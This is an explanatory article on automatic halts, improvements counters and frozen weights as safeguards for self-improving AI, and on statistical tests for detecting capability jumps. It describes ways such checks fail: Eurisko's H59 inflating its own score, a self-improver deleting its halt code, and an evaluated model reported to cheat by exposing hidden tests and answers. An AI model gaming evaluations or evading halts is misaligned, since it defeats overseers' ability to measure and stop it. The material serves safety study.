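# Automatic halts and frozen models as safeguards for self-improving AI

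## Self-improving AI and the idea of an automatic halt

A self-improving AI is a system whose work includes raising its own ability or that of its successors. Such a system might get better faster than its makers can follow, and people who worry about this have proposed two rather mechanical safeguards. One is a circuit breaker, a mechanism that automatically slows or stops the system when a measure of its ability or self-improvement crosses a set limit. The other is to freeze what the system has learned, so that it can use its knowledge on a task but cannot add to it. Both leave the system's goals exactly as they were. (The name "circuit breakers" also belongs to an unrelated method of 2024, which blocks a model's harmful outputs by disrupting the internal states that lead to them.)

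The worry is older than today's language models, and so is the first program to which it plausibly applied.

### Eurisko

Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, conceived Eurisko in 1976 as the successor to his program AM, the Automated Mathematician. AM began with 115 concepts from set theory and a few hundred heuristics, or rules of thumb, such as starting to explore a concept by finding examples of it. It used these rules to combine and alter concepts, and arrived at arithmetic and then prime numbers. After about 200 discoveries, it found little more of value. Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, reports that the share of good concepts in its output fell from 62.5 percent to under 10 percent. Lenat concluded that the problem was the rules, because he had written them for sets and AM was by then working on numbers, with no ability to create new rules.

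*EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983) describes Eurisko, a program that stores each heuristic in the same format as any other concept, so that heuristics can operate on heuristics. In one episode, a rule for generalising any operation with a long record of success picked out a heuristic labelled H12. The program made a looser copy of H12 by replacing an "and" in its conditions with an "or". The copy passed the first, quick test of relevance far more often than the original but was truly relevant no more often, so the program deleted it. Eurisko then wrote several new rules, each of which would have prevented the mistake, and tried them out. Two survived, one of them a ban on replacing "and" with "or" in the conditions of a heuristic.

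The program's best-known success came in a war game, Traveller, in which each player spends a trillion imaginary credits on a fleet of spaceships. Eurisko simulated battles between fleets, drew design rules from the results and used those rules to design better fleets. It won the American championship in 1981 with a fleet of 96 mostly slow, heavily armoured ships, and won again in 1982, under changed rules, with a quite different fleet. Lenat let the program run overnight, but he went through its output about every twelve hours of machine time, deleting the rules he thought invalid and rewarding those he liked. He claimed 60 percent of the credit for the win and gave Eurisko 40.

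Lenat found a fault in Eurisko that matters for any attempt to measure a self-improving system. The program scored every rule for its worth, and a new heuristic, H59, soon had nearly the highest possible score. Lenat found that H59 did nothing useful and was adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program made a valuable conjecture. Eurisko's rules had access to all of its code, which would have included any safeguard he wrote, so he eventually set aside a small layer of code that the rest of the program could not modify.

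Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a researcher at the Singularity Institute, discussed Eurisko in *Creating Friendly AI* (2001). When Lenat switched the program on, Yudkowsky wrote, "the sole safeguard was the impossibility of a hard takeoff", meaning a rise from modest to far superhuman ability too fast for people to respond. He thought the risk was real but tiny. It disturbed him that, as far as he knew, nobody had considered it, whereas physicists on the Manhattan Project had taken seriously the remote possibility that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and three of them eventually wrote a paper with the calculations.

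The phrase "sole safeguard" is largely fair to Lenat. His paper describes limits on time and memory for each task, a check for infinite loops, and the protected layer, but nothing that would have stopped the program for improving too quickly. His morning inspection would have caught only a slow change. However, there was fairly strong evidence that the program could not improve that quickly. Lenat had designed Eurisko so that it could rewrite even its own control code, and he reports that every such change produced bugs.

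### One program, or a whole laboratory

Eurisko is an example of the simpler of two forms of self-improvement, in which one program changes its own rules and then runs on the changed rules. Such a program can also improve in ways other than editing its code. *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety* (Turchin, 2018) distinguishes improvement in hardware, learning, code and the goal system, and divides these into around thirty sublevels. Turchin expects diminishing returns on each one, but the gains could multiply across levels, so many small optimizations might together carry a system somewhat past human ability even if none of them alone set off a chain reaction.

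In the second form, a laboratory trains a model, and its staff use that model to write code, run experiments and look for flaws in the training method. The laboratory then uses the results to train the next model. No program has to edit itself, and the first model need never change. The organisation improves as a whole, people and models together, and each cycle includes slow steps such as a training run, a round of tests and a decision to spend the money. A safeguard that would suit Eurisko by counting a program's changes to itself from inside that program would have no such changes to count here.

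Present-day systems are also built differently from Eurisko, and the idea of freezing depends on the difference. A language model is a neural network that stores what it has learned in its weights, a very large collection of numbers that training sets and that determine how the network turns an input into an output. The weights normally do not change when somebody uses the model. The text of the current task (the instructions, the documents, and the model's own output so far) is its working memory, which affects every answer during the task and which the system erases afterwards. A scaffold is ordinary software that supplies this text, runs the tools the model calls on, such as a web search or a programming environment, and then calls the model again with the results. It may also save notes or files for later tasks, which remain after the working memory is erased.

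Eurisko had no such division, because it kept its concepts, rules, performance records and most of its machinery in one store that it could rewrite. Modern models do have separate parts, so developers can at least ask which part should be read-only.

### Hard takeoff

The argument that self-improvement might run away goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In 1965 he reasoned that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design a still better machine, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion". The philosopher Nick Bostrom later put the speed of the process into a simple equation, given in *Superintelligence 6*, a discussion of his book:

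rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how difficult that is. If people supply steady effort and the difficulty stays the same, ability rises linearly. If the system itself supplies the effort, in proportion to its ability, the rise becomes exponential. If the difficulty also grows in proportion to ability, the rise is linear again. Much of the dispute about takeoff is over whether optimization power or recalcitrance grows faster.

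Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, uses the first nuclear reactor to show how much a small difference can matter. A chain reaction grows exponentially if k, the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces, is above one, and dies out if k is below one. In December 1942 Enrico Fermi brought his pile in Chicago to a k of 1.0006. Its output doubled every two minutes, and he shut it down after twenty-eight minutes. The growth was that slow only because about 0.6 percent of the neutrons come late, from the further breakdown of fission products. If the prompt neutrons, which are released immediately, had given the same k on their own, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second, and the same fourteen doublings would have taken 1.4 seconds. Yudkowsky adds that uranium is no evidence about AI, but the example does show that a change of less than one percent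 in one quantity can turn a person with a control rod from an adequate safeguard into a useless one.

He sets out three cases for AI along the same lines. If each improvement yields less than it took to make, the process dies out. If the return is slightly above break-even, AI gradually speeds up the whole economy, and people have some chance to react. If the return is large, and quick enough that the system can reinvest its gains without waiting for a new chip factory, the result is a hard takeoff.

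Definitions of a "hard" takeoff vary in speed. Bostrom's slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, his moderate one months or years, and his fast one minutes to days. Other usage is looser. LessWrong's *AI Takeoff*, for example, calls a rise over years or decades "soft". In a 2008 post, *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky wrote that his argument did not need a takeoff in a week and would still hold if it took two years.

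The choice of safeguard depends heavily on how fast the system improves. With an inspection every twelve hours, like Lenat's, a system whose ability doubled once a month would gain a little over one percent between inspections, and a careful person would have weeks to notice the trend, argue about it and act. If its ability doubled once an hour, it would grow 4,096-fold between inspections. Inspecting more often helps only to a limited extent, because a person must also understand what the numbers mean, rule out a fault in the instruments, and find somebody with the authority to stop the run. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2*, which argues against a fast takeoff, also says that existing institutions would have effectively no time to check a rise that took only days or hours. Yudkowsky's two-year takeoff does leave time, provided that people know about it. A commenter on his post pointed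 out that if the AI became visible after one year, the world might have another year to destroy it, and the reply was that a project could perhaps keep its secret for two years.

There are decent reasons to doubt that the fast case will happen. Another commenter on the same post objected that self-improvement need not cascade. A program that learns to optimise one kind of loop can speed up all of its own code once, but then it gains nothing more from the trick. Eurisko's history supports this objection. It discovered that a fast equality test in its programming language could sometimes replace a slower one, and it made the substitution throughout its own code; a few of the changes were improvements and most were bugs. Turchin adds that testing takes time. Confirming that a new version of a chess program is one percent better takes more than 10,000 games between the two versions, or about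 a day on a home computer. The testing burden grows steeply with the complexity of the system, but a self-improver that skips the tests accumulates errors.

A reader of Yudkowsky's *Hard Takeoff* raised a different doubt. If the runaway phase starts only once an AI is good enough to rewrite a textbook on AI, people might have years or decades of warning. That seems right, and it is a reason to build safeguards early. But this objection, like the others, concerns how likely a hard takeoff is and doesn't give people more time to act once one has begun, which is why proponents want a halt that works without waiting for a person.

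Yudkowsky thinks that whether a fast rise would be a disaster depends strictly on the system's goals. He uses the term Friendly AI for an AI whose goals benefit people and continue to do so as it grows more capable. The second condition is harder to meet because the goals have to survive a very long series of changes that the system makes to itself, and he does not believe that good intentions or testing can guarantee this. In his view, a halt gives the people working on this problem a chance to catch up.

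### Halting and freezing

The circuit breaker takes its name from an electrical device whose operation has four distinct parts: a measure, a trigger, a response and a restart. The device measures the current in a wire. Current above the rated limit triggers the response, which is to open a switch and cut the power. The power stays off until somebody restarts it by closing the switch, preferably after finding the fault.

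Each part of a circuit breaker is harder to design for an AI. Ability is not a physical quantity like electric current, so designers have to choose a stand-in for it, such as test scores, speed of research or the improvements counter that Yudkowsky proposed in 2001, which is a running count of a system's changes for the better. As H59 showed, a measure can become unreliable if the system's own rules can reach it. The trigger has to distinguish a real jump from ordinary variation in progress. The response might be to let the system keep working but stop it from improving itself or, more severely, to save its full state and switch it off. In a laboratory, no single program is the self-improver, so a halt may have to stop training runs or stop staff from using a model for research. The thresholds that AI companies have written for AI-accelerated research are attempts at triggers for this kind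 of halt. The restart is the easiest part to forget. Somebody must decide that the system may continue, after a check that the system could have failed, or the halt only delays the same jump.

A circuit breaker allows the system to improve and halts it when the improvement goes too fast, whereas freezing is meant to prevent the improvement altogether. The developer stores the weights as a frozen image, a copy that a computer can run but not change, and leaves the system only a working memory that is erased after each task. Freezing needs no measure of improvement and no trigger, so it avoids the risk of a halt that comes too late. However, it also stops the system from learning in the ordinary, useful sense, and it assumes that a system can become more capable only through changes to its weights.

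Lenat's program AM is a partial test of that assumption. AM could not change its heuristics, but it could keep the concepts it found and build on them. The fixed heuristics eventually brought it to a standstill, but only after it had progressed from sets to prime numbers.

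## The 2001 design: counting improvements and stopping in stages

In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky described a safeguard that Lenat could plausibly have added to Eurisko. The improvements counter is a short piece of ordinary code that slows or stops a program if it improves itself too fast. It is meant to produce what he called a controlled ascent, a temporary delay in self-improvement that lets human guidance catch up.

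He summarized controlled ascent as "Slow down and ask for directions." He thought such a delay might be necessary because a system's capacity for a hard takeoff depends on its computing power and its skill at rewriting its own code, not on the state of its goals. A project could therefore reach the dangerous point with its work on goals barely begun. He also argued that this problem gets worse the later the first working AI arrives, because there will be more computing power to run it on, so a takeoff becomes possible at a lower level of intelligence and goes faster once it starts.

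### What the counter counts

His example is an imaginary program called RSIS (for "recursively self-improving system"), a primitive AI with roughly the architecture of Eurisko. RSIS can make improvements such as creating or improving a heuristic, successfully adjusting a parameter or making a discovery. Each improvement adds one to the count, regardless of its importance.

By this list, Eurisko's trouble with H12 would have counted as several improvements, one for the faulty copy and one for each new rule that followed, even those that did not survive. The counter is therefore closer to a measure of activity than of progress. This is reasonable for a program like Eurisko, where a burst of rule-writing would be an early sign of something unusual. It does not work well for neural networks, because a single training step adjusts nearly all of a network's weights. A literal count of parameter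 changes would be meaningless and would pass any limit almost immediately.

In the first version of the design, RSIS normally makes 1,000 improvements a day. If it makes 50,000 in 24 hours or less, a second piece of code pages the programmers and triggers a save-and-shutdown, which stores the system's full state and then switches it off. Yudkowsky does not derive these numbers. The limit is fifty normal days' work, which is far above ordinary variation, and he thought it would probably still be early enough for the programmers to come in the next morning and sort things out before the system reached the stage of rewriting all its own code.

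The code checks the count every time an improvement registers. Yudkowsky rejected an hourly check because a machine that made full use of 2 GHz transistors, the hardware of the time, might advance very far in an hour. At two billion steps a second, an hour is about seven trillion steps. Checking at every improvement takes almost no computation, since the computer only compares two numbers.

### Counting what nobody has looked at

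Yudkowsky then suggests a more general version, which drops the 24-hour window and counts improvements that no programmer has validated. A programmer can press a button or type a command to clear from the count every improvement made up to, say, half an hour ago. The limit stays at 50,000, so the system can make more improvements before halting if programmers validate them more often.

If RSIS makes its usual 1,000 improvements a day and the programmers validate before they go home, the halt should never trigger. If it is making 10,000 an hour, and the programmers are watching with interest but see no reason to slow it down, they can keep validating and let it run at full speed. They would have to press the button every four hours or so. They could also all take a two-week holiday at the same time. A normal fortnight produces 14,000 improvements, so RSIS would reach the limit only if it had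 sped up considerably, and it would then slow down until somebody came back, checked it and validated. (Yudkowsky hoped that a programmer on holiday would still respond to an alert.)

The weak part of this version is the validation. He says pressing the button can simply mean that the programmers have been watching and the system still looked all right half an hour ago. A programmer who examined all 1,000 of a normal day's improvements in eight hours would have 29 seconds for each, and at 10,000 an hour almost three would go by every second. At those speeds, programmers can do little more than judge whether the system's general behaviour looks normal. A bored programmer could also press the button without looking at anything, and the counter would still restart.

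### Why not simply switch it off?

A save-and-shutdown is easy to program, but Yudkowsky thought it too extreme as a first response and "verging on the adversarial". He pointed out that the programmers would have a great deal of work to do before they could safely wake the AI again, and they would have to do it without the AI's help. He thought it much safer for the AI to stay awake but not improve itself until it could talk to the programmers.

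The likely number of false alarms supports the same conclusion. A program may find one good trick, improve rapidly for a few hours and then level off, so a jump usually isn't the start of a takeoff. Yudkowsky expected almost every alert to be false in this sense, and programmers who lost a night's work to each one would soon be tempted to raise the limit or remove the feature.

He therefore replaced the single shutdown with stages. At 10,000 unvalidated improvements, the system sends the programmers a preliminary alert, which he calls a nice extra. At 50,000, it stops pursuing self-improvement but keeps running. Some learning may continue automatically, so he allows another 1,000 improvements before concluding that the suspension has failed. At 51,000, the system saves and shuts down. For a somewhat more intelligent system, in which the first two stops are goals that the AI accepts, he adds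 an emergency shutdown in plain code at 51,050.

Yudkowsky also had mundane uses in mind. Even if the system's rapid improvement will soon level off, it is better for this to happen with the team present than at three in the morning, and a system left running overnight shouldn't be unrecognisable the next day. Lenat might have liked such a feature for his own overnight runs. The suspended state also lets programmers make a set of coordinated changes without the system altering itself in the meantime. Yudkowsky recommended the counter for every recursively self-improving system, including those not intended as a step towards general intelligence. It requires no new research, and he estimated that it gives 90 percent of the possible benefit for 10 percent of the effort.

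The design is much vaguer about what happens after the halt. The programmers are supposed to check the system, do enough work on its goals to match its ability, and then restart it, but he doesn't say what test the system must pass first or how long they would have. He thought the time available would depend on the public mood, and he worried about a global panic if people learned that a takeoff was under way. He wanted a project in that position to call his institute's adviser on Friendly AI (a post that the institute still hoped to fund) and tell nobody else, not even him. He conceded that a fast controlled ascent might be impossible for a commercial project that had done only the minimum on goals, because it would have so much work left.

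### A worked example

Yudkowsky does not work through a takeoff with these numbers, so the arithmetic here is new and only the thresholds are his. Suppose RSIS starts at 1,000 improvements a day, its rate doubles every hour, and nobody validates anything. The total after *t* hours is then

N(t) = (1,000 / 24) × (2^t − 1) / ln 2 ≈ 60 × (2^t − 1)

The total reaches 50,000 after about 9.7 hours. By then the rate is nearly 35,000 an hour, about 830 times the starting rate, and the next 1,000 improvements take under two minutes. The table compares this with a rate that doubles every day and with a constant rate. The last two rows assume that the suspension at 50,000 has no effect.

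| Unvalidated improvements | Response | Rate doubles every hour | Rate doubles every day | Rate stays at 1,000 a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Preliminary alert | 7.4 hours | 3.0 days | 10 days |
| 50,000 | Self-improvement suspended | 9.7 hours | 5.2 days | 50 days |
| 51,000 | Save-and-shutdown | under 2 minutes later | 40 minutes later | 1 day later |
| 51,050 | Emergency shutdown in plain code | 5 seconds later | 2 minutes later | 72 minutes later |

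If the programmers leave at 6 p.m. and the hourly doubling begins then, the alert goes out at about 1:20 a.m. and the suspension begins at about 3:40 a.m. A programmer who answers the alert has more than two hours to act. One who wakes only when the suspension begins has less than two minutes to find out whether it is working, so the last steps have to be automatic. Without any halt, RSIS would make about 246,000 improvements by 6 a.m., when the first inspection would be due on a twelve-hour schedule like Lenat's.

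The same example shows why Yudkowsky was right about hourly checks. A check at the ninth hour would find about 31,000 improvements and trigger no response. The next would find more than 61,000, past every limit in the table. The system would then go straight to a late shutdown, with no chance to stay awake in the suspended state.

With daily doubling, the stages work much as he intended. More than two days pass between the alert and the suspension, and the rate at suspension is only about 36 times the original. If the programmers validate everything once every 24 hours, the count restarts each time and RSIS gets further before it stops. The first alert then comes late on the fourth day, and the suspension about fifteen hours into the seventh. Under the same routine, a rate that doubled every month would take more than five months to trigger the halt, and the programmers would clear a slightly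 larger total each day. The counter would be of little use against a rise that slow, although people would at least have months to notice it.

If each press of the button clears only improvements more than half an hour old, validation can't keep a very fast run going indefinitely. In the hourly case, the most recent half-hour alone would contain 50,000 improvements after about eleven and a half hours, and RSIS would suspend itself even if a programmer pressed the button continuously. Yudkowsky offers the half-hour only as an example, but it is useful because it limits how fast the system can improve without suspending itself, even with human approval.

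### The gaps

Yudkowsky admitted that the counter would miss a takeoff that came from better improvements rather than more of them. He first described the trigger as a sharp rise in the number or quality of self-improvements, but the code he then specified counts only the number. To illustrate how large this gap is, suppose that every improvement raises a system's ability by the same small percentage and that the gains compound. At 0.001 percent each, 50,000 improvements raise ability by about 65 percent. At 0.01 percent they multiply it by almost 150, and at 0.1 percent by more than 10^21. At that last rate, an ordinary day of 1,000 improvements would nearly triple the system's ability, and programmers who validated every evening would never get an alert.

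The count can also be too high. Eurisko's faster equality test was a single idea, but a counter might have registered each successful substitution as a separate improvement.

A related gap is that a system might become a full general intelligence within its first 50,000 improvements. Yudkowsky mentions this in half a sentence and offers no remedy. A lower limit would help a little but cause more false alarms. There is also no principled way to choose the limit, because nobody knows how many improvements separate a program like Eurisko from general intelligence, or whether counting improvements is a sensible way to measure that distance. Fifty normal days' worth of improvements may be far too cautious a limit or far too late, depending on the system.

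He also thought there was a relatively high chance that the AI would remove the feature by accident. A self-improving program looks for faults in its own code. If it finds an unexplained routine that does nothing useful for months and then stops the program from improving, it may well mistake the routine for a bug and delete it. He proposed making the halt trigger early, before the system can rewrite everything, so that the programmers can add the explanation before they restart it.

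Lenat's protected layer would prevent that particular accident, but it would not make the count reliable. The events to be counted happen in the unprotected part, and the protected layer would depend on that part to report them. Yudkowsky mentions that "invisible" improvements might build up in hidden parts of a system, and he hoped that an inventive AI would notice them and tell the programmers. But that would require the AI's cooperation, which a simple counter can't provide.

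Omohundro (2008) was more pessimistic about such restrictions in general. He wrote that there are endless ways around internal restrictions unless their designers formulate them extremely carefully, and that trying to stop or limit self-improvement probably won't work. His disagreement with Yudkowsky is smaller than it may seem, because Yudkowsky meant the plain-code version for systems too primitive to notice that something has switched off their self-improvement, and did not expect it to restrain a more advanced one.

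### What became of the document

According to his April 2001 announcement, *"Friendly AI" appears at last!*, Yudkowsky began *Creating Friendly AI* in September as a short companion to a longer paper on AI design, but after eight months it was more than twice as long as the rest of that paper. He circulated it for comment and launched version 1.0 in June.

Yudkowsky has since disowned the 2001 design, though only as part of a blanket statement. On his website, he asks readers to treat anything from 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name, and adds, "I do not share his opinions." Tiiba, a commenter on LessWrong, quoted an earlier, harsher version of the page as calling most of his old writing "horrifically obsolete", and asked which ideas he had given up. The answer Tiiba received was about Yudkowsky's former belief that a superintelligence would probably discover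 the correct moral values by itself, which is unrelated to the counter.

About ten years after publication, a reader noticed that the institute's FAQ still linked to the document and asked whether it was worth reading. In the resulting thread, *CFAI doc in SIAI FAQ*, one commenter agreed with Yudkowsky that it was obsolete, but knew people at the institute who thought it made important points that appeared nowhere else. Another said that his later proposal, Coherent Extrapolated Volition, had largely replaced it. That is true only of its account of the objective, since Yudkowsky (2004) presents *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* as an update to the part of the theory that says what Friendliness is. A new account of the objective does not settle how to slow a system down while people are still working towards it.

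The institute later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and reissued *Creating Friendly AI* under its new name, with no warning on the title page or in the preface that the author had disowned it. This is weak evidence of endorsement, since organisations often keep old papers available. MIRI's *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* describes promoting Friendly AI as the institute's primary approach, but the counter does nothing directly to bring about Friendly AI.

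Yudkowsky's 2008 post *What I Think, If Not Why* comes closer to a criticism of the counter, although it was not written as one. In his default case, researchers with only a shallow understanding build an AI that improves itself haphazardly. Its changes are improvements on balance, but some may shift its values. Eventually it is intelligent enough to guarantee the effects of its own changes, and from then on it keeps whatever values it has. A counter would have added one for each earlier change, whether or not that change shifted the AI's values. If the total stayed below 50,000, or the programmers kept validating because the AI still looked all right, nothing would have stopped the AI.

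## Detecting a sustained jump in task performance

The improvements counter would miss a system that made better changes rather than more of them. A trigger based on task performance would catch it, because that trigger depends only on what the system can do. A single very effective edit could set it off, even though thousands of trivial ones would not. Such a trigger also suits a laboratory, because staff can give every new model the same tests, whether people or earlier models improved it.

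Testing for a jump in task performance is slower than using a counter, which registers an improvement as the system makes it. A gain in ability shows up only after the change has taken effect and somebody has run the tests.

Proposals differ on what should trigger the halt. Turchin's circuit breakers, which he lists among the ways to prevent runaway self-improvement, would secretly monitor the system's behaviour and thought processes and stop it at signs of dangerous activity rather than at a rise in ability. A more recent post, *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, proposes a halt once models can complete tasks that take a person two months. A system could reach that fixed level of ability slowly or quickly. A jump trigger instead compares the system's progress with what its makers expected, and it has to ignore a single good result, which may be luck.

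### Tasks and the expected trend

*Jolting Technologies* (2025), a paper on whether AI progress is accelerating, gives criteria for tests that could show a change of pace. A test should have a record of about five years or more, be widely used and relevant to core abilities, and have scores fine-grained enough to estimate a rate of change. Few tests meet the first criterion and remain useful. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, finds that benchmarks (standard sets of tasks) tend to saturate within one to three years, when the best models score so close to the maximum that further gains hardly show. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), leading models already score over 90 percent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam that *Jolting Technologies* gives as an example.

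A test can also be too hard to show improvement. GPT-2 was much more capable than the first GPT, yet both would score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. A laboratory that had relied on FrontierMath in 2019 would have missed this progress.

The Epoch Capabilities Index is meant to avoid both problems. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind it, jointly estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability, using models that have been tested on several of the same benchmarks. New benchmarks can then replace saturated ones while scores stay comparable over time. On this scale Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150.

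Using data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen in a nearly straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year. It also publishes a range that should contain the next record-setting model's score 90 percent of the time. For 9 June 2026, the trend value was 162.0 and the range was 158.9 to 166.9. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 that day, and it scored 162.5. The width of the range implies a standard deviation of about 2.4 points, or two months of normal progress, so a model that arrives one month ahead of schedule is well within normal variation.

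### The cumulative-sum test

Factories have had the same statistical problem for a long time. A machine that fills bottles varies slightly from one bottle to the next, and the owner wants to know when it has shifted for good. One of the standard tools is the cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, which adds up the departures from normal:

S(n) = max(0, S(n−1) + z(n) − k), with an alarm when S(n) > h

Here z(n) is the distance of the nth score above the trend, in standard deviations, and S starts at zero. Subtracting the allowance k from every reading keeps small departures from accumulating. S can never fall below zero, so a long run of below-trend scores can't hide a later jump. JMP's *One-Sided CUSUM Charts* calls the limit h the decision interval.

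With k = 0.5 and h = 5, a lasting jump in ability of 2 standard deviations adds 1.5 to S per reading on average, so S goes 1.5, 3.0, 4.5, 6.0 and the alarm comes at the fourth reading. A single score 4 standard deviations above the trend raises S to 3.5. If later scores return to the trend, S falls by 0.5 per reading and reaches zero after seven more. A single spike of more than 5.5 standard deviations would trigger the alarm by itself, so it would be sensible to repeat the test before acting on such a result.

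Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, recommends setting k at half the size of the jump that matters. The common default of 0.5 is therefore best for a jump of one standard deviation. A laboratory that cared only about jumps of two standard deviations would do better with k = 1 and a matching limit.

The limit h determines how long a jump must last before anybody acts on it. Statisticians describe the result by the average run length, the average number of readings before an alarm. As SAS puts it in its software documentation, the run should be long when nothing has changed and short after a shift. A well-known approximation by the statistician David Siegmund gives the average run length as

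(e^(−2Δb) + 2Δb − 1) / (2Δ²), where Δ is the size of the jump minus k, and b = h + 1.166

With k = 0.5, it gives these values:

| Limit h | Average readings between false alarms | Readings to catch a jump of 1 standard deviation | Readings to catch a jump of 2 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 119 | 6.4 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 938 | 10.3 | 3.9 |
| 8 | 19,100 | 16.3 | 5.9 |

Raising the limit from 3 to 5 seems worthwhile in theory, since it delays detection of the larger jump by little more than one reading and makes false alarms about eight times rarer. At a limit of 5, false alarms are an average of 938 readings apart, which is about 78 years for a team that tests its system monthly but only 39 days for one that tests it hourly. The interval can also vary widely. In a worked example by the software company SigmaXL, the median run to a false alarm was 255 readings, with large variation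 around it.

The figures in the table are optimistic when applied to AI because they assume a known trend and independent errors with a bell-shaped distribution. In practice, analysts estimate the trend from about a dozen models, and one flawed benchmark can affect the scores of many models at once.

Waiting for certainty is also riskier here than in a factory, because a self-improving system gains more ability during the wait, while a bottling machine that has shifted usually goes on making the same mistake. For this reason, *OpenAI's red line* objects to a threshold of five times the normal pace "sustainably for several months". If "several" means six, roughly three years' worth of progress could occur before the halt.

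### The speed-up of 2024

Epoch's data contain one real change of pace that can be used to try the test. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch estimates a trend of 6 points a year for earlier kinds of model and 14 for reasoning models. Suppose a laboratory had taken the slower trend as normal and treated every new record as a reading. The scores, trend and scatter below come from Epoch's figures (with the trend extended by a month for the last row), but the test is not Epoch's.

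| Record-setting model | Release | Score | Expected score | z | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 12 September 2024 | 136.6 | 132.6 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| o1 | 17 December 2024 | 142.7 | 134.3 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31 March 2025 | 144.6 | 136.1 | 2.8 | 5.3 |

The alarm goes off at the third reading, six and a half months after the first. This overstates how well it would have worked at the time, because Epoch fitted the slower trend to data up to February 2025 and knew by then which models belonged on it. A laboratory in 2024 would have had fewer data points and a less certain trend line.

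The alarm would also have come later if progress had sped up without a jump. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds that reasoning models brought both a one-off jump and a steeper trend. With only the steeper trend, z would have started near zero. New records came every seven or eight weeks on average, so a rise in the trend from 6 to 14 points a year would have added about 0.4 standard deviations to z at each reading. S would have passed 5 at the sixth reading, more than ten months after the change.

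Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* looks back over 149 models released up to December 2025 and tests 5,000 possible dates for a break in the trend. The best fit is 8 April 2024, when the pace rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. Even with twenty months of data after the estimated break, its date is still uncertain, with a 90 percent range from March 2023 to August 2024. The range for the size of the speed-up is also wide, from 1.3 to 3.1 times.

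Detection may not have needed twenty months. The *Rosetta Stone* paper tested a similar method on simulated data, and the method usually detected a doubling of the pace within two or three months. Noise affected detection time far more than the size of the speed-up did. Raising the noise eightfold made detection take about four times as long, whereas a fourfold speed-up was only slightly quicker to detect than a twofold one. However, the simulations used fairly plentiful data. The paper's example has 600 models over ten years, or 60 a year, while Epoch's later analysis had about 37 a year.

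The method also raised many false alarms. In simulated histories with no speed-up, it reported one 38 percent of the time on average, and between 14 and 54 percent depending on the noise and the period observed. If one history in ten contained a real speed-up and the method caught every one, fewer than a quarter of its alarms would be real, so most automatic halts based on them would be unwarranted. The paper therefore recommends using the method with other evidence to flag cases for investigation, and suggests that techniques designed for sequential testing, which include the cumulative-sum test, might do better.

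When the same paper applied its method to the real record, it again found a break in April 2024, but the speed-up was 1.95 times, just below the paper's trigger of 2. An automatic halt set at 2 would have missed a change that Epoch now considers clear. A threshold of 1.9 would have caught it, but neither number has any deeper justification. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a shorter account of the paper, adds that real accelerations may be more gradual than the single sharp break the method looks for.

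Whether a jump is detected can also depend on which tasks are measured. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* examined four measures and found strong evidence of a speed-up in three, all weighted towards programming and mathematics. It found none in the fourth, which was built from a benchmark called WeirdML V2. That benchmark gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that Epoch suggests developers' recent training methods have not concentrated on. It also had only about a year of earlier data, too little to rule out a speed-up with confidence. Still, a trigger that relied on WeirdML V2 alone would probably not have fired, and it is hard to know in advance which tasks a self-improving system will get better at first.

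After a real jump, somebody must also decide what counts as normal from then on. Claude Fable 5 is almost exactly on the trend line for reasoning models and about 19 points above the old line. If the laboratory still uses the old line, every new model will trigger the halt. If it keeps refitting the line to recent models, a gradual acceleration will always look normal and never trigger the halt. The improvements counter had the same weakness when programmers cleared a slightly larger total each day.

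### Three readings of one model

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses a measure that is easier to interpret, called the time horizon. It is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* points out that the tasks are mainly in software and research engineering. The estimates are also rough. Epoch's copy of the data gives Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, a horizon of 4.8 hours, with a range of 1.8 to 20.4 hours. That range covers three and a half doublings, or about fourteen months of progress if the horizon doubles every four months.

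In June 2026, METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in which the scoring method affected the result more than any of the factors above. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that would decide its score. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR normally counts attempts that involve cheating as failures, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours (95 percent interval 5 to 40). Excluding them gave 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400), and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours.

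Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the stricter score, 11.3 hours, is about level with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, so a detector using that score would have registered no jump. The 270-hour score is more than four and a half doublings higher, or about a year and a half of progress at four months per doubling. It would also put Sol close to the two-month limit proposed in *OpenAI's red line*, since two months of full-time work is about 350 hours. The stricter score is five doublings short of that limit.

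Cheating could reasonably be scored as either failure or success. It isn't the skill the tasks are meant to test, and a model that takes a shortcut may be unable to do the work honestly. But finding a flaw in the test is itself an ability, and a worrying one in a system that a safeguard is supposed to contain. Eurisko's H59 got its high score in a similar way. A laboratory would need to settle the scoring rule before the test, because choosing it afterwards would amount to choosing whether to halt.

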